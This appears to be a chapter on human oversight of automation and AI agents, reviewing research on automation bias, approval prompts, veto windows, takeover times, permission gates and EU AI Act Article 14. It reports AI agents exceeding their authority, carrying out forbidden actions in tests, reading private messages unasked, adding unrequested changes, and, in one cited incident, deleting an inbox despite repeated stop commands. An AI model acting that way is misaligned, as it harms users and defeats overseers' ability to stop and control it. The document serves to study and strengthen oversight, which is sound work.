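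### Approving what a machine suggests

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Linda Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They steered with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

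Skitka had told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Students with the aid still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

Both errors are forms of automation bias. The students made them even though, on average, they underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was actually 94%. The aid still helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it.

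Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 students, 48 of them working alone and the rest in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference, though that person was also busy with multiplication problems. Displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction didn't help, and telling students that they must check didn't clearly help either. Students who were taught about automation bias and how to avoid it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

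Students in a laboratory have little to lose, so it is useful to test professionals too. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested 30 Boeing 757 pilots on eight simulated descents, each with a hidden conflict. Either the instruction from air traffic control contained incompatible goals, or the flight computer was going to carry it out badly. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the plan go ahead, especially under time pressure.

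Pilots did worst when the computer did more than they expected. On a 757, for example, changing the landing runway could make the computer delete altitude limits that the crew had already entered, even if the new runway was parallel to the old one. A pilot who checked only the runway would miss the deletion. Similarly, an engineer who checks only the repair she asked an AI agent to make can miss another change that the agent added.

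Making pilots answerable for their decisions had no significant effect on their performance when Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried it on airline-type flights in a simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had made them answerable, double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful people. Pilots also tended to remember seeing evidence they had expected but that wasn't there. After an incident, a log of what the approver opened is therefore better evidence than her memory of what she checked.

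### Approving what an AI agent does

In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each used one of four displays to review requests from an AI agent. Half of the requests would have broken a restriction the user had set, some only in combination with earlier steps.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
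|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary approval prompt | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| More detail about the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| A log of the earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| A statement of the consequence, with evidence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

People approved more than half of the unsafe requests when they saw the ordinary prompt. They approved a substantially smaller share when they had better information, although the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance.

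Suppose again that a failed payment system costs $5,000 a minute, that the agent proposes a wrong repair 10% of the time, and that each wrong repair costs $200,000. If reviewers did as well as in the experiment, replacing the ordinary prompt with the consequence display would prevent about $6,200 of damage per decision, while the extra 17 seconds of delay would cost about $1,400. Reviewers would also reject more good repairs, which would cost about another $3,150 per decision if each of those rejections prolonged the outage by 12 minutes. That leaves a net saving of about $1,650 per decision, which would become a net loss if each wrong rejection prolonged the outage by half an hour.

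Real reviewers also see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did. The researchers expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, and other recent work suggests they are right. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed software developers and found that, among those who carefully reviewed most of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help, since 70% of the developers who knew of an incident or a worrying practice often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. That difference may simply be because heavy users hear about more incidents and face more prompts.

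In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), people who work with software described clicking through familiar prompts and giving up on the details when they were tired or short of time. A hundred approvals in a row therefore don't prove that an agent should be given more authority.

Finished work can be as hard to check as a single request. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent through six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such mistakes. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

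Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task when they found the mistake and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. An engineer may not have those extra five minutes during an outage.

A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that supervisors can become less alert very quickly when an agent has a good record.

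These experiments confirm Skitka's main result, that people miss a machine's errors if nothing else draws attention to them. They also suggest that gathering the relevant evidence for people works better than reminding them to verify. This agrees with the trauma-room experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, in which clinicians made better decisions with AI information and advice than with neither.

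### Vetoing in the time left

A veto window adds a deadline, after which silence counts as consent. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a similar arrangement with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers. In the proposed system, aircraft would choose more of their own routes, and the controller would step in only for exceptions. Deciding when to step in is difficult because there is little evidence of a problem early on, and waiting for more leaves little time to solve it.

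Few experiments have measured how many wrong actions people stop as the time to veto them shrinks. The design in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) comes close. Drivers had 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to accept or overrule an automated car's suggestion. These limits were severe, since drivers in an earlier experiment by the same researchers had needed up to 3.5 seconds on average. But an alarm sounded when the time ran out, whereas with a real veto window the car would have carried out its suggestion.

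Other studies of oversight either measure something else or lack time pressure. *Don't blame me* (2026) gave people up to seven seconds to choose an action for a drone in trouble or reject all the options, but it aimed to find out how responsible they felt. The workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) had no direct time pressure.

Two experiments that Mastrianni and colleagues review suggest that people would veto less often if the window were shorter. In one, people saw an AI prediction at the start of a task, and they corrected wrong predictions less when they had less time. In the other, people made their own decision first, and with less time they were less likely to change it after seeing the AI's advice. People in a hurry seem to stay with whatever came first, which in a veto window is the machine's plan.

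In the approval experiment, people who saw the consequence display stopped 76% of unsafe requests, but half of the decisions took more than 33 seconds. If the agent had gone ahead at 33 seconds, people would have stopped roughly 38%, assuming slow reviewers were as accurate as fast ones. That is less than the 45% they stopped with the ordinary prompt and no deadline. Reviewers who knew about the deadline would probably hurry, and could then make more mistakes.

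### Taking over from a machine

Someone who takes over has to understand the situation as well as react to it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people doing a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored rules. When the program failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do. Their awareness depended partly on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought people were less aware probably because they had gone from actively working on the task to passively watching it.

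A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments comparing lower and higher degrees of automation. It used rank correlations, which are 1 if performance improves with every step up in automation and −1 if it worsens with every step. The average correlation was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it failed and people had to do the task themselves. People's awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation increased, with an average correlation of −0.29.

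The trade-off looked much steeper when the machine went from analysing information to choosing actions, with correlations of 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This would be a reason to let an AI agent diagnose an outage but leave the choice of repair to the engineer. However, only two experiments contributed to the −0.90. Rank correlations also don't measure the size of an effect, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt whether the ranking method can support any conclusions about degrees of automation.

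Some researchers had hoped that intermediate levels of automation would avoid the trade-off. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored such levels in a control task. The meta-analysis found no level below which automation brought its benefits without the drawbacks.

Studies of drivers provide far more data on takeover speed. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total. The time from a warning or hazard to the driver's first response, such as braking or steering, averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages for particular groups ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from a test with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no need to hurry.

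| Comparison within the same study | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time before the hazard, compared with less | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device, compared with not | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Doing a hands-free visual task, compared with no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Receiving a takeover warning, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Taking over a second time, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
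| Warning by sound, compared with a visual warning only (few studies) | 1.41 seconds faster |

A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 82 metres in 2.72 seconds. But Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that an average is a poor basis for a safety margin, because the drivers who crash tend to be unusually slow. Suppose individual times average 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds and the long upper tail typical of reaction times. One driver in a hundred would then need more than seven seconds, or 210 metres. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and drivers who know they are in an experiment may be more alert than usual.

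Takeover time also doesn't measure whether the driver did the right thing. The captain of the Boeing 747 near San Francisco disconnected the autopilot without difficulty, and the aircraft then rolled and dived. An engineer who takes over from an AI agent has more to work out than a driver, because she needs to know what the agent has already changed. Drivers' takeover times won't apply to her job, but distraction and lack of practice probably slow her down too.

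### Which safeguards researchers have tested

Some of the best evidence is for limits on an agent's authority. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* also tested an automatic gate that compared each action and the steps before it with the user's restrictions. The tests used two small AI models and tasks designed to lead them into forbidden actions. Without the gate, the models carried out such actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs. With it, they did so in 6 and 7, but each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks. The gate missed more violations when its records of what the agent had done were incomplete, which could easily happen during an outage.

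People do less well when they set the limits themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants, including all seven that went too far. The remaining participants set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and private data.

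The group with advance rules blocked only 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for those who decided on every action and 54% for those with the model's help. (The difference between 40% and 54% could be chance.) The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. Their "never" rules blocked all 31 excessive actions they covered. Yan recruited some of the rule writers later and didn't assign them at random, which weakens the comparison between groups. Still, a bank that wants to stop its agent from deleting a database should forbid the deletion rather than require the agent to ask.

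Driving researchers have tested early warning extensively. Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier reviews, which suggest that less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver to take over successfully, and that ten seconds seems adequate. Drivers given more time respond more slowly but tend to take over better. There is no comparable evidence on how much warning an on-call engineer or a robotaxi's remote staff would need, which probably depends on how much the warning explains.

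Researchers have tested ways to undo an agent's actions, but not how people make approval decisions when told an action can be undone. Kaya and colleagues showed that suitable backups can recover data after an agent deletes it. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that approval prompts also show whether an action is recoverable. This seems sensible because it would show a tired engineer which prompts deserve her attention. But it might also lead people to approve anything marked "reversible" without reading it, which would be dangerous if the label were wrong. Researchers could test this by adding the label to an approval experiment and making it wrong in some cases.

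The argument for a stop control that leaves the system safe comes mostly from accidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites an agent that began deleting the contents of a Gmail inbox and carried on despite repeated commands to stop. An agent has to interpret a typed command like any other message, so a stop control should cut off the agent's access from outside. But cutting off access can leave a repair half-finished. A company could test the effects of this without a psychology experiment, by stopping its agent after each step of a rehearsed repair and checking whether customers can still use the service.

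Practice clearly helps, but researchers have mostly tested practice *with* the machine. Drivers were a second faster on their second takeover, and Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions once they understood automation bias. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their code had performed. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden mistakes before this feedback and 51% afterwards, but the study had no comparison group without the feedback, so practice alone may explain the gain.

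The case for regular practice without the machine, which Bainbridge recommended in 1983, rests more on argument than on evidence. Such practice should preserve engineers' ability to diagnose faults, but it may do little to keep them alert once the machine is back on. If supervisors become careless after the machine gets one task right, an annual exercise won't keep them vigilant. Planting occasional mistakes in ordinary work might do more, as long as the mistakes can't reach a live system.

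### What the EU requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. These measures should suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action.

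The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or ambulances, decides which call gets a crew first, or triages emergency patients. It also includes safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies such as water and electricity. The Act excludes AI used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover Patriot or a battlefield triage system. Cars and aircraft come mainly under separate EU safety laws. An agent that repairs a bank's payment system probably isn't on the list.

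The original timetable applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. A hospital or dispatch centre should check whether the later date has taken legal effect before relying on it.

Whether a supervisor can meet these requirements in seconds depends on what she knows beyond what the software tells her. Suppose software gives an emergency call low priority, and a dispatcher has five seconds before the next call. If she heard the caller struggling to breathe, she can overrule the software at once. If she has only the software's summary, five seconds isn't enough to find out what it left out. Knowing about automation bias won't make up for the missing information. Even the students to whom Skitka had explained the bias followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

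A company could perhaps satisfy the letter of Article 14 with a clear display, a training course and a stop button. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets a more demanding standard for real oversight. Training should include cases in which the machine is known to be wrong, and overriding it should not hurt overseers' careers. Overseers should also have information about the system's confidence and limits when they make a decision. A dispatcher with five seconds to act can still benefit from the training and job protection, but she can't read much of that information.

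For decisions this fast, most oversight has to happen beforehand, when people set limits and rehearse failures, and afterwards, when they review what the system did. During the event, a person can at best respond to an obvious alarm and press stop, which helps only if stopping is safer than carrying on. When a triage system halts, patients keep waiting, so stopping it safely would have to include handing the queue to staff who can still sort it themselves.
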